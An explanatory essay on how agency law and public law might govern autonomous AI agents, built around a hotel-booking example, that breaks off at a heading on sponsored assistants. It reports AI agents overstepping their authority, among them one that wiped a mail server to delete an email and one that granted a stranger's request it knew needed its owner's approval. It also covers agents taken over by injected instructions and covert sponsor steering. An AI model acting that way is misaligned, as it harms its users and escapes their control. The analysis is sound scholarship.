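# Governing relations between humans and autonomous AI agents

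## Who deals with an AI agent, and in what position

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and taking actions with limited human supervision. People use AI agents to book travel, buy groceries, negotiate prices, screen job applicants and send messages. Nearly all of these tasks involve someone besides the person who asked for them, such as a hotel, a shop, a job applicant or the recipient of a message. It is still unsettled what these people owe one another and what they can expect of the software between them. Two older bodies of law offer models: the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, and public law, which limits what officials may do with their power. Lawyers have long used "agent" for a person who acts for someone else, but "human agent" is clearer now that the word also refers to software.

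Estimates of how many people use AI agents vary widely. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reported in September that 8% of US adults use agentic AI, citing a survey by the public relations firm Channel V Media. Five weeks later Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reported that 68% use an AI agent at least once a week, citing a survey by the fraud-prevention company SEON. Five weeks is too short for use to have grown that much, so respondents probably understood the term differently, with some counting ordinary chatbots. McKinsey's yearly survey of businesses uses a stated definition, close to the one above. Its latest results, in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), show that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27%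 a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

### Goal, plan, action

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent acts on its answers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that an agent is usually a language model combined with software that supplies planning, memory and tools. Planning means breaking a large goal into smaller tasks. Memory is external storage the system can draw on as needed. Tools connect the agent to websites and programs, so it can run a search, fill in a form or make a payment. Each action changes something, and the agent uses the result to determine its next step.

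Suppose Ana tells her AI agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for under 600 euros. The agent is an app run by a travel company, using a model that another company built. It compares hotels, finds that the best match is full, chooses another and pays on that hotel's website with Ana's card. Ana hasn't said which neighbourhood or cancellation terms she wants, or whether the 600 euros should cover the tourist tax, so the agent has to ask her or decide for itself.

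In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, observed in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that most AI for consumers had so far worked as a tool, leaving users to coordinate, monitor and act. With a tool, Ana would have received a list of hotels and booked one herself.

### Degrees of autonomy

How autonomous Ana's agent is depends on who sets the goal, who picks the means and who can stop it, and these need not be the same party. Ana sets the goal and the agent picks the means, but whether she can stop it before it pays depends on the app's design.

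Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a scale around the user's role. Applied to Ana, the five levels look like this:

1. Operator: Ana plans and searches, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises reviews when she wants it to.
2. Collaborator: the two divide the work, and Ana can take over the agent's share at any moment.
3. Consultant: the agent makes the plan and asks for her preferences as it goes. She can pause it and request changes, though she may have no way to take over.
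4. Approver: the agent chooses the hotel and comes to her only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as paying.
5. Observer: the agent books. Ana can read a log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The same model with the same tools could run at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision developers make, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. Software that runs all day in the background without supervision is highly autonomous, even if it can only call a calculator.

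Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a different scale, which runs from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. They intend the levels to help decide where oversight is necessary, since an agent that follows a fixed workflow may need very little. But a scale that counts tasks partly measures competence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, points out that most evaluations of autonomy, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, rely on capability benchmarks. For relations between people, the user's role seems the better measure because it shows who was in a position to object.

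Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, add a distinction from earlier work by Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini between the tasks a system can do alone and the tasks someone has entrusted it to do alone. Progress in AI keeps enlarging the first category, but the second grows only when people hand tasks over, and many are reluctant to. In a YouGov survey, 56% of Americans said they would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% insisted on approving every transaction. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults across 45 everyday and work scenarios, found milder reluctance. Participants would let AI carry out large parts of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

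An approval step gives less protection than it appears to if the user clicks through it. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money with one simple approval poses risks close to those of an agent that needs none. An off-switch cannot undo what the agent has already done. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene before it is complete. If Ana opens the log a minute after the agent has paid for a non-refundable room, switching it off will not get her money back.

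### The companies behind the agent

Ana calls it her agent, but two companies also influence what it does. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work, here the travel company. One firm can be both, and a user who sets up an agent on her own computer may be her own deployer. The developer trains the model to follow some instructions and refuse others, and may also fix how often the agent has to check with its user. AutoGPT, an early AI agent from 2023, needed the user's consent for certain actions, and Kolt notes that its developers planned to relax this requirement over time. This would have made the agent more autonomous even if users had not changed their instructions.

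The deployer's influence is harder to see. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the user's instruction, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer. The travel company could likewise favor a seller when the agent spends Ana's 600 euros. So it is risky to assume that Ana controls the agent because it serves her. She controls the goal and perhaps the off-switch, but others control most of how the agent pursues that goal.

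### Five positions

Ana is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. She cares whether it did what she wanted and whose interests it served in the process. Computer scientists have worked on the first question for years under the name of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users actually have. They have paid less attention to the second, as Riedl and Desai complain.

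The hotel is a counterparty, meaning that it deals with the agent but is not the agent's principal. It needs to know whether there is a real customer behind the booking, who that is, and whether the booking will hold if Ana later says she never wanted it. It has no particular interest in whether she likes the room. Counterparties like the hotel are central to the law of agency, but according to Riedl and Desai, the standard model of an agent in computer science includes only the agent and its programmer or user.

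Suppose that Ana's agent, while comparing prices, reserves rooms at four hotels with free cancellation and releases three of them a day later. A family looking for a room that evening finds one of the hotels full. They are bystanders who never dealt with the agent, made no agreement with anyone and probably don't know why there was no room. Any duty the agent had to them would have to be a duty to people in general, because it could not come from a contract or from Ana's instructions. The practice also matters much more when a hundred thousand agents do it than when one does.

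Someone subject to an agent's decisions is in a weaker position than a counterparty. If the Lisbon hotel uses an AI agent to screen applicants for a job at reception, an applicant can decline to apply but cannot bargain over how the agent ranks her. Her concerns are whether the decision is fair, whether she will hear the reasons, and what entitles the hotel to decide in this way. Many people object to AI agents making such decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that, in a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier slot for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% did not want AI used at all. Yet 72% had used at least one major AI tool, so these answers hardly reflect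 a dislike of the technology in general.

In the last position, a person deals with an agent that acts for no one. For example, the travel company might go bankrupt without anyone shutting down its servers. Its agent might then keep asking the hotel to change a booking for a customer who closed her account long ago, and the hotel's manager would have no one to call. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Kolt quotes, compares such agents to "space junk", forgotten satellites that may collide with working ones and set off further collisions. People have to find out who set up the agent and who has the authority to turn it off before they can argue about fairness or compensation.

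One person can hold several positions at once, because each describes a relationship with a particular agent. Ana is the principal of her own agent. If the hotel answers through an AI agent, she is also that agent's counterparty. If the hotel's agent scores guests for fraud risk and turns her down, she is subject to its decision as well. A rule that helps her in one position can hurt her in another. For example, a rule that lets agents keep price limits secret would protect her budget, but it could also keep her from learning the hotel's lowest price.

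### Two legal models

The law of agency is the part of private law that determines when a person is bound by what someone else does for them, and what the two owe each other. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship that arises only when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is also fiduciary, so the human agent must put the principal's interests first. Ana's AI agent acts on her behalf in some sense, and she has some control over it, but software does not agree to anything, as Riedl and Desai point out. The *Restatement* classes computer programs, like telephones, as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it qualifies this with "at present".

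Public law limits the power that officials such as tax inspectors and parole boards hold over people who did not choose to be subject to it and usually cannot take their case elsewhere. Officials may use only the powers the law gives them, and only for the purposes for which it gives them. They must act fairly, which often means hearing the person concerned and giving reasons, and a court can set aside a decision if they fail to. These rules mostly do not apply to private companies. An employer who turns down an applicant must obey discrimination law, but does not ordinarily owe her a hearing. An AI agent that screens job applicants for a hotel therefore has power over them somewhat like an official's, but does not have an official's duties.

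Either body of law could "carry over" to AI agents in a strong or a weak sense. It carries over in the strong sense if the same rule applies, so that a court would treat Ana's agent as it treats a human travel agent. It carries over in the weak sense if only the reason for the rule applies, and a different rule has to serve it. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a human agent with authority to spend $100 on a courier spends $150 and has to pay the extra $50 personally. An AI agent has no money of its own, so that rule cannot apply to it as it stands. The reason for the rule, that principals should not have to pay for spending they ruled out, still holds, and it might justify making the deployer or the developer pay instead.

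Scholars disagree about how far the strong sense can go. Kolt reports that Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying the doctrine grows with the system's autonomy. This might reconcile the two camps. Simon Chesterman thinks nearly the reverse, because a principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's actual or apparent authority (roughly, the power the principal gave the agent or led others to believe it had). The more an AI agent strays from its user's direction, the more often its acts will fall outside that authority, and agency law will then place liability on the agent itself, which cannot pay. Chesterman's objection seems right about the strong sense, at least for the worst cases. It has much less force against the weak sense, which Kolt himself adopts. He uses the structures and vocabulary of agency law to analyze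 AI agents and does not claim that its rules already apply to them.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, a business answers for an AI agent as it would for an employee, even if a third party designed or provides it. A consumer dealing with the hotel's agent therefore gets much the same protection as if a receptionist had made the mistake, and nobody has had to decide whether software can be an agent in law. In public law, the weak sense would work similarly. The applicant for the reception job might have a claim to reasons and a second look, even without the kind of formal hearing a parole board owes a prisoner, if officials have such duties because people need protection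 from power they cannot easily escape. If officials have these duties because they act in the name of the whole public, she has no such claim against a hotel.

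## What an AI agent may do in its user's name

Suppose Ana's agent finds nothing suitable in Lisbon for under 600 euros and books a refundable room at 640. Or suppose it finds a 610-euro room that costs members of the hotel's loyalty scheme 560, so it signs Ana up for 25 euros a year and books at the members' price. In the law of agency, whether these bookings bind her depends on the agent's authority, which is its power to change her legal position through its actions. Lawyers disagree about whether software can have authority. The consequences of that disagreement are easier to see after working through both bookings as if a human travel agent had made them.

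### Actual and apparent authority

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. The belief has to be reasonable, so a sincere misreading is not enough. The agent must also hold that belief when it acts. An instruction from Monday may authorise nothing on Thursday if Ana's trip has obviously been cancelled since.

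Express authority covers what the principal spelled out. Implied authority covers whatever else is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives" (Restatement, section 2.02). Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law-school text, gives the example of an agent who has to drive a package across the country and may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even though the principal never mentioned it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a Texas case in which authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transport.

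An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. An agent therefore cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) points out that actual authority also rests on a reasonable belief, but the belief is the agent's rather than the third party's.

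Two American cases show how far this goes. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a record company that hired singers for recitals. The company had told its agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the agent promised the singers unconditional fees. In 1917 the courts held the company to those fees, because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. In the other case, from 2006, a man bought railcars for about $115,000 with a cheque that bounced. The seller sued a company that had given the buyer an e-mail address at its domain, and lost. The court observed that if an address were enough, a night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president.

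If the principal later ratifies, or approves, something the agent did without authority, the law treats the act as authorised from the start.

These are American rules, and a booking in Lisbon may fall under another country's law. But Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority* collects similar principles of international commercial law. Under them, an agent's authority extends to whatever is reasonably necessary for the principal's purposes, and an act beyond that authority does not bind the principal unless the agent had apparent authority.

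### Ability, permission and authority

Ana's agent is able to book hotels because a company trained it and connected it to a browser. It has technical permission to pay because her card details are stored in the app and nothing blocks the payment. Neither the ability nor the technical permission gives it authority to spend 640 euros.

An agent can have permission to do far more than its user has authorised. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, report a case in which an AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single e-mail. The agent had the access it needed, but nobody could reasonably think that authority to delete a message includes authority to wipe the server. An agent can also have its user's authority but lack permission. For example, Ana may authorise her agent to shop on a website whose owner blocks it. Amazon and Perplexity are in court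 over roughly this issue.

Human agents have always been able to do more than they are allowed to do. A house-sitter with a key, for example, could let in a hundred guests. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who saw this as the basic problem of fiduciary relationships: an agent can use delegated power for more purposes than it was granted for. People stay within their authority mostly because of their judgment and their fear of being sued. Fear of lawsuits doesn't restrain software, so more depends on its judgment and on the permissions it is given.

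### The 640-euro room

Under section 2.02, an agent that knows what the principal means by an instruction must follow that meaning. Otherwise, it must follow the meaning a reasonable person in its position would give the instruction. Under either test, "under 600" doesn't include 640. The right to a refund makes the mistake cheaper to fix, but it doesn't change Ana's instruction.

In an example from Desai and Riedl, it is three in the afternoon and you hand your assistant an urgent document that has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. You pick up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The choice was probably within the assistant's authority, since you stressed the deadline and, unlike Ana, never mentioned price.

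Her agent would have a better case if the 640 euros consisted of 592 for the room and 48 in tourist tax. She never said whether the limit included the tax, and a reasonable person could have read it as a limit on the room rate. It would also help if she had seen the agent exceed her limit on two earlier trips and had not objected, because a court considers past acquiescence when deciding how an agent could reasonably have understood its instructions.

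If the agent had no actual authority, the hotel can still argue that the agent had apparent authority. The hotel's position is like the singers', because the price was ordinary, the payment on Ana's card went through, and nobody outside the app knew about the 600 euros. A working card is also a stronger sign of authority than an e-mail address, because a card is meant for paying. I expect the hotel would win on these facts if it knew it was dealing with Ana's agent. If the software filled in the web form just as Ana would have, the hotel had no belief about any agent's authority, and the dispute is then about how contracts form.

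### The loyalty scheme

The second booking costs 585 euros in total, which is within the limit. The difficulty is the membership. Joining could be incidental to getting a room under 600 euros, just as buying petrol is incidental to driving. But the membership would continue after the trip, with a yearly fee and probably regular marketing.

Open Casebook describes a case in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed a client's hospital admission papers, which included an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign that agreement. Open Casebook also gives the example of an agent whose task is to buy first-edition gaming books and who signs a purchase contract with a clause sending the buyer's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. The agent's authority to buy the books does not cover that clause.

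By the same reasoning, the agent probably has authority to pay a one-off fee for a discount on this booking, but probably not to buy a membership that renews every year until Ana cancels it. Websites routinely bundle such extras with purchases, and an agent that treats every box on the checkout page as part of the task will often accept things its user never considered.

### What Ana's silence does

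Suppose the app notifies Ana of the 640-euro booking and she does nothing. Whether her silence ratifies the booking depends mostly on what she knew. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. DeMott, in *Ratification*, also requires knowledge of all material facts, but she accepts that courts may sometimes infer consent from silence, for instance when earlier dealings would lead the other side to take silence as a yes, or when the principal receives and keeps the benefit.

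Courts have inferred ratification from fairly ordinary evidence. In *Khaghan v Mehdizadeh*, a New York court held that a trustee had ratified a sale by texting "great news on the sale" and "Mazel Tov", accepting the proceeds and never objecting. The Washington Supreme Court (1905) treated a principal's silence over several months as approval of an agent's departure from instructions, reasoning that principals should object within a reasonable time. According to DeMott, South African law is stricter and requires that the intention to ratify be the only reasonable interpretation of what the principal did.

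If Ana reads "640 euros, free cancellation until Friday" and lets Friday pass, she has probably ratified the booking, and if she sleeps in the room she almost certainly has. If the message said only "Your Lisbon hotel is booked", her silence is much weaker evidence of ratification. It is harder to judge her silence when the details appear only in an activity log she never opened. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) summarises a decision that a company had not ratified unlawful advertising texts sent by a firm acting for it, because the company neither knew of the violation nor had information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. An alert showing a price above Ana's limit would give her a reason to investigate. A line deep in a log hardly would, and a deployer should not be able to claim her consent by putting the price there.

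Ratification can also be unfair to the hotel. DeMott compares it to an option, because the principal can wait to see how prices move before deciding, while the other side may have turned away other customers. This matters little with a refundable room, since the hotel sold that flexibility anyway. It would matter more if Ana could ratify only the parts she liked, but the Restatement requires her to ratify a transaction as a whole or not at all. She therefore cannot keep the 560-euro room and disown the membership that produced the price.

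Ana can approve the booking without forgiving whoever made the mistake. By the time she notices it, every other hotel may be full, and she may keep the room only to avoid a worse loss. DeMott explains that this is why the law softens the effect of ratification between principal and agent. Ana could accept the room and still complain to the travel company about the extra 40 euros.

### Reading a vague instruction

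Ana's instruction left fewer gaps than one that Kolt discusses, in which a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to turn this into $1 million within a few months by selling online. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed the task as a test of AI ability, but it is also a good test of authority, because the user has not said which platform to use, what to sell, to whom, or how to advertise it.

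The instruction clearly allows the agent to open a seller's account, buy stock and pay for advertising. It does not cover borrowing another $500,000 in the user's name, because the user set the stake at $100,000. Nor does it cover selling counterfeits, since an agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions and no reason to treat an open-ended one as permission to break the law. Choices such as putting the whole sum into a single product fall in between. A tenfold return in a few months requires large risks, so the user seems to have accepted some chance of losing the money, but it is unclear how large a chance.

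The law requires the agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants done and to use its discretion for the principal's benefit, so it may not exploit a gap in the instruction for itself or for someone else. A principal who grants wide discretion must accept reasonable decisions that turn out badly. Riedl and Desai see a close parallel in computer science, where programmers cannot list every constraint on a system's behaviour and so try to train it to respect values they never wrote down. They also compare actual authority to a program's specification, the description of what the program is supposed to do.

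When an AI agent does something its user wouldn't have approved, it is often because it pursued the goal at the expense of the user's other interests. One shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees. Desai and Riedl repeat a hypothetical from OpenAI researchers in which a user asks an agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys a plane ticket to Japan.

When an instruction is unclear, an agent can ask the user what they meant. Kolt notes that a human agent sometimes has a duty to seek clarification, and suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often. But an agent that asks about everything is not much use, because every question takes the user's time. A sensible rule would be to ask when the plausible readings would have very different consequences or when the action is hard to reverse. Even an agent that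 recognises it should ask may not do so. Cheong and colleagues describe one that recognised it should consult its owner before granting a stranger's request about the file system, and then granted it anyway.

### Passing the task on

An agent running a shop would probably hand parts of the work to others. They are legally its subagents if it appoints them to carry out functions it has agreed to perform for the principal, and it is responsible to the principal for what they do. An agent usually may not appoint subagents, but Kolt gives two exceptions. The agent may do so if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has communicated, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency, when it cannot reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests.

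The first exception will often depend on custom. Someone who gives an AI agent a shop to run can expect it to use other software. It is less obvious that the user has agreed to let it hire people, though this is technically easy. In a test of GPT-4, researchers used the model to recruit a crowd worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The second exception should rarely apply to an AI agent, since it can usually message its user in seconds.

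It can also be hard to tell a subagent from a tool. If Ana's agent asks another program for a list of prices, it is using a tool. If it asks the program to pick a hotel and pay, it is passing on discretion that Ana gave it. The second program should then be under her 600-euro limit as well, because an agent cannot pass on more authority than it has. But the second program can follow the limit only if the first agent passes it along. An agent that forwards only Ana's card number and the words "book a hotel in Lisbon" has given the second program more permission than it had the authority to give.

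### Does the law of agency apply?

So far a human travel agent could have stood in for the software. The argument that the same rules govern AI agents runs as follows:

1. An AI agent acts on its user's behalf.
2. It acts subject to the user's control.
3. The user and the AI agent have both consented to this.
4. The AI agent can bear the duties that an agent owes.
5. Therefore the user and the AI agent are principal and agent, and the rules on authority apply to them.

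The first three premises come from the Restatement's definition of agency. The fourth is included because agency is a fiduciary relationship, which is meaningless if one party cannot owe duties.

The first premise holds for Ana, at least in the ordinary sense of "on behalf of" and setting aside whose interests the software really serves, but it doesn't hold for every AI agent a person uses. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, describes a traveller who tells an airline's own AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The software looks helpful, but it belongs to the airline, and the traveller is at best the third party.

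Cheong and colleagues mainly challenge the second premise, agency law's assumption that one principal directs one agent. Several parties shape what an AI agent does: the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds an application around it, and the user who types the request. The user can neither see nor change most of what the others do. Because the model processes everything it reads in the same way, it may also follow instructions from a stranger. In one incident, someone obtained administrator access just by using a false display name in a new channel.

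Imperfect control alone doesn't defeat the premise. The Restatement's commentary says that "no agent is an automaton", and human agents also answer to employers and professional bodies. Cheong and colleagues accept that human arrangements can be complicated, but reply that an employer influences a human agent from outside, whereas a developer builds the AI agent's reasoning. I think this difference rules out any claim that the AI agent owes its user undivided loyalty. It matters less to the rules on authority. A court can decide whether the 640-euro booking binds Ana from what she said to the agent and what the hotel could reasonably believe, without knowing who trained the model. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee argues that existing agency law cannot handle the hidden influence of developers, whom she calls "shadow principals", but she proposes adapting that law rather than abandoning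 it.

The third premise fails as stated because software doesn't consent to anything. The travel company could consent instead, by agreeing in its terms to act for Ana. The company would then be her agent and would use the software to do the job. *Agents Aren't Agents* similarly concludes that the provider is the only plausible legal agent and would bear full responsibility for what the software does. It rejects the idea that the software could be the company's subagent, because a subagent must be liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. An AI agent has no assets to pay with and follows its developer's instructions over its user's. Providers may not agree to be legal agents, however, since many write their terms to limit their liability.

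On the fourth premise, the orthodox view is that a machine or program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary (Kleinberger 2011, a textbook). Agency law requires very little ability of an agent, and even a child can bind an adult principal to a contract. But the agent must be a person, meaning someone or something that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Corporations are persons in this sense, unlike programs. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, puts a program in the same class as a typewriter or a fax machine.

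But the Restatement classes programs as instruments only "at present". Powell argues in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the drafters had in mind simple automated systems, which follow their programming in predictable settings, and that systems able to handle unexpected events need a different rule. That may be a reason to reconsider the classification, but it doesn't show that an AI agent can pay damages.

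The strict form of the argument therefore fails at the third and fourth premises. But treating the agent as an instrument has awkward results. As DeMott explains, a malfunction would then have the same agency-law consequences for the user as a malfunction of any other device, such as a fax machine, even if nobody anticipated it. Ana could not tell the hotel that her agent lacked authority. She would have to rely on whatever relief contract law gives for mistakes.

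This is the best reason to treat sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents, as Chopra and White propose in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Users would then be bound only by what their agents do within actual or apparent authority. If a hotel's system let Ana's agent pay 64,000 euros for a room because someone misplaced a decimal point, the hotel could not reasonably believe she had authorised the payment, and she would owe nothing. In *The Law of Artificial Agents*, Chopra describes the theory as one of legal agency "with or without legal personality", so it does not require making software a legal person first.

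Chesterman objects that an AI agent cannot pay, as a human agent would have to, when it exceeds its authority. Limiting Ana's liability could therefore leave an innocent hotel with the loss. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law exists partly to stop people who use agents from escaping the consequences of that choice. On this view, it would be odd to make the hotel pay for a choice that Ana and the travel company made. Chopra and White's proposal works much better if the deployer is liable where a human agent would have been.

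Desai and Riedl avoid the question of status. They use the law of agency as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and look for ways to do both through engineering. The law sets limits on a human agent and punishes breaches afterwards, but a software interface can prevent some breaches by accepting only certain requests. Prevention makes more sense for an agent that no penalty can deter. However, this approach doesn't help a court decide who pays for a breach that happens anyway.

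### Putting authority into technical form

Developers already have several ways to write a user's authority into software. Each would handle Ana's two bookings differently.

A scoped credential lets an agent perform only certain operations. Instead of her password, Ana gives the agent a token that expires after a week and allows it to search and make bookings but not change her address. In a fuller version, called authenticated delegation, the token also links the agent to her and to the limits she set, so a website can check both before dealing with the agent. However, these limits only specify operations, and the agent's authority depends on the purpose of each operation. Permission to create bookings covers both the room she wanted and the one at 640 euros. Similarly, the agent that reset the mail server had access that allowed absurd uses as well as sensible ones.

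A spending limit, such as a virtual card capped at 600 euros, would block the 640-euro room. It would also block the room at 592 euros plus 48 in tax, which Ana had arguably authorised and might have been happy with. Because the cap checks only the price, it would allow the 585-euro booking with the loyalty scheme, which she probably hadn't authorised.

Signed mandates are meant to record more of what the user wanted. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a user can sign an "intent mandate" that sets out in advance what the agent may buy and on what conditions, or a "cart mandate" that approves particular items at a particular price. The cryptographic signature makes the mandate hard to forge or alter. A mandate could also change the legal position. A hotel that has seen a 600-euro ceiling cannot reasonably believe that the agent may pay 640, so the agent's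 apparent authority shrinks to match its actual authority. But the hotel also learns Ana's budget, and may be less willing to offer her a room for 500. A signed mandate can still be ambiguous. If Ana signs "hotel in Lisbon, under 600 euros", it is unclear whether the limit includes tax.

A confirmation step is the simplest fix for the 640-euro room. The agent asks, Ana says yes, and she has given express authority before anyone pays. But her yes covers only what the screen showed her, and "Confirm booking: 585 euros" leaves out a membership that renews every year. Desai and Riedl's method seems most useful to me here, because the law of ratification already requires the principal to know the material facts, which is a decent standard for the screen. By that standard, the app would have to show the membership, the renewal fee and the fact that Ana never asked for either.

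Withdrawing an agent's authority can take more than cancelling its token. Ana can cancel a token in a second, which ends the agent's permission on any website that checks the token. But under the Restatement, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as the counterparty can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. If a hotel has dealt with the agent all year and takes its bookings by e-mail, Ana should also write to the hotel to say that the agent no longer acts for her.

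## Whose interests the agent serves

Suppose Ana's agent has narrowed its search to two equally good hotels in Lisbon. Hotel A costs 590 euros and pays a 12% commission, or 70.80 euros, to the developer of the model behind the agent. Hotel B costs 540 euros and pays no commission. Both are under Ana's limit of 600 euros, so the agent is authorized to book either. If it books Hotel A, Ana pays 50 euros more than she had to, and she will probably never find out.

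### Loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure

The law of agency deals with such conflicts by giving human agents duties to their principals. Lawyers often call all four of the main ones fiduciary duties, though the Restatement keeps that word for loyalty:

- Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Kolt lists what this rules out: profiting from a transaction made for the principal, helping the other side, competing with the principal, and using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.
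- Care means using the competence and diligence that agents normally use in similar circumstances.
- Obedience means following lawful instructions and staying within the authority granted.
- Disclosure means making a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the task. If the two later disagree, the agent has to prove that the disclosure was sufficient.

An agent can be inaccurate without being disloyal. If Ana's agent misreads hotel B's price as 640 euros and books hotel A, it has made a mistake, but it hasn't put anyone else's interests ahead of hers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents strongly favour products in certain positions on a page, which is a failure of accuracy unless someone is selling those positions.

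An agent can also be accurate and disloyal. It could tell Ana, truthfully, that hotel A is clean, central and within her budget, and leave out hotel B. Accuracy tests would hardly catch this. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling chatbots to work advertisements into their answers lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

Requiring the agent to obey Ana doesn't help her either, because both hotels satisfy her instruction. A duty of loyalty covers what she left out. Without one, Kolt explains, principals would have to write instructions against every way an agent might exploit a gap, and Ana would have to add "and don't choose a more expensive hotel because somebody is paying you".

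### The two hotels under three rules

Under a duty of loyalty, the agent must book hotel B or get Ana's consent to hotel A. Under the Restatement, a principal's consent is valid only if the agent has disclosed all material facts and dealt fairly, and if the consent covers a particular transaction or type of transaction. A sentence in the app's terms saying "partners may pay us" would probably not meet these conditions.

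A third way to be loyal is to allow commissions but give Ana the benefit of them. A human agent who takes a secret commission usually has to hand it over to the principal. If the developer passed the 70.80 euros on to Ana, hotel A would cost her 519.20 euros, which is 20.80 less than hotel B. A loyal agent should then book hotel A.

If the rule only requires disclosure, the agent may recommend hotel A as long as it tells Ana about the commission. How much this helps her depends on what the agent must disclose and when. A "Sponsored" label leaves out the fact she would care about most, that an equally good hotel costs 50 euros less. If Ana lets the agent book without asking her, she sees the label only after she has paid.

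An agent that owes its user no duty can, like a shop assistant, push whatever has the best profit margin. It still cannot legally deceive the user, since consumer law forbids deception in any relationship. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a ranking that looks objective but secretly depends on payment as potentially deceptive. So in practice, even an agent with no duty to its user may have to disclose some information.

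### Why Ana can't just check

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party relies on another whose interests differ from its own and whom it cannot fully observe. Unlike the legal definition of agency, this one covers software without any dispute about the software's legal status.

Some of the trouble comes from hidden information, which the agent or its maker has and the principal lacks. When Ana chooses an app, she can't see which hotels pay the developer. The rest comes from hidden action, where the principal sees the result but not what the agent did to reach it. Ana sees a booking for 590 euros, but not the step at which the agent eliminated hotel B.

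Agency costs are the total cost of these problems. In a 1976 paper, Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined them as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the loss that remains after both. Suppose it takes Ana 15 minutes to compare prices herself and she values her time at 20 euros an hour. Checking then costs her 5 euros, which is worthwhile if it saves her 50. But if only one purchase in twenty hides a 50-euro loss, each check saves her 2.50 euros on average, so it makes sense for her not to check, and a developer could collect commissions for years as a result.

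Even a careful check can miss steering that happens before the agent makes a choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that favours a sponsor through its choice of questions. Ana's agent might ask whether she would like a pool, which hotel A has, and never mention breakfast, where hotel B is better. If she says yes, a separate program that knows nothing about the commission picks hotel A, and the log records that it followed her stated preference. The test used synthetic shoppers, so it shows that the method can work but not whether any company uses it.

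### What assistants do when a sponsor pays

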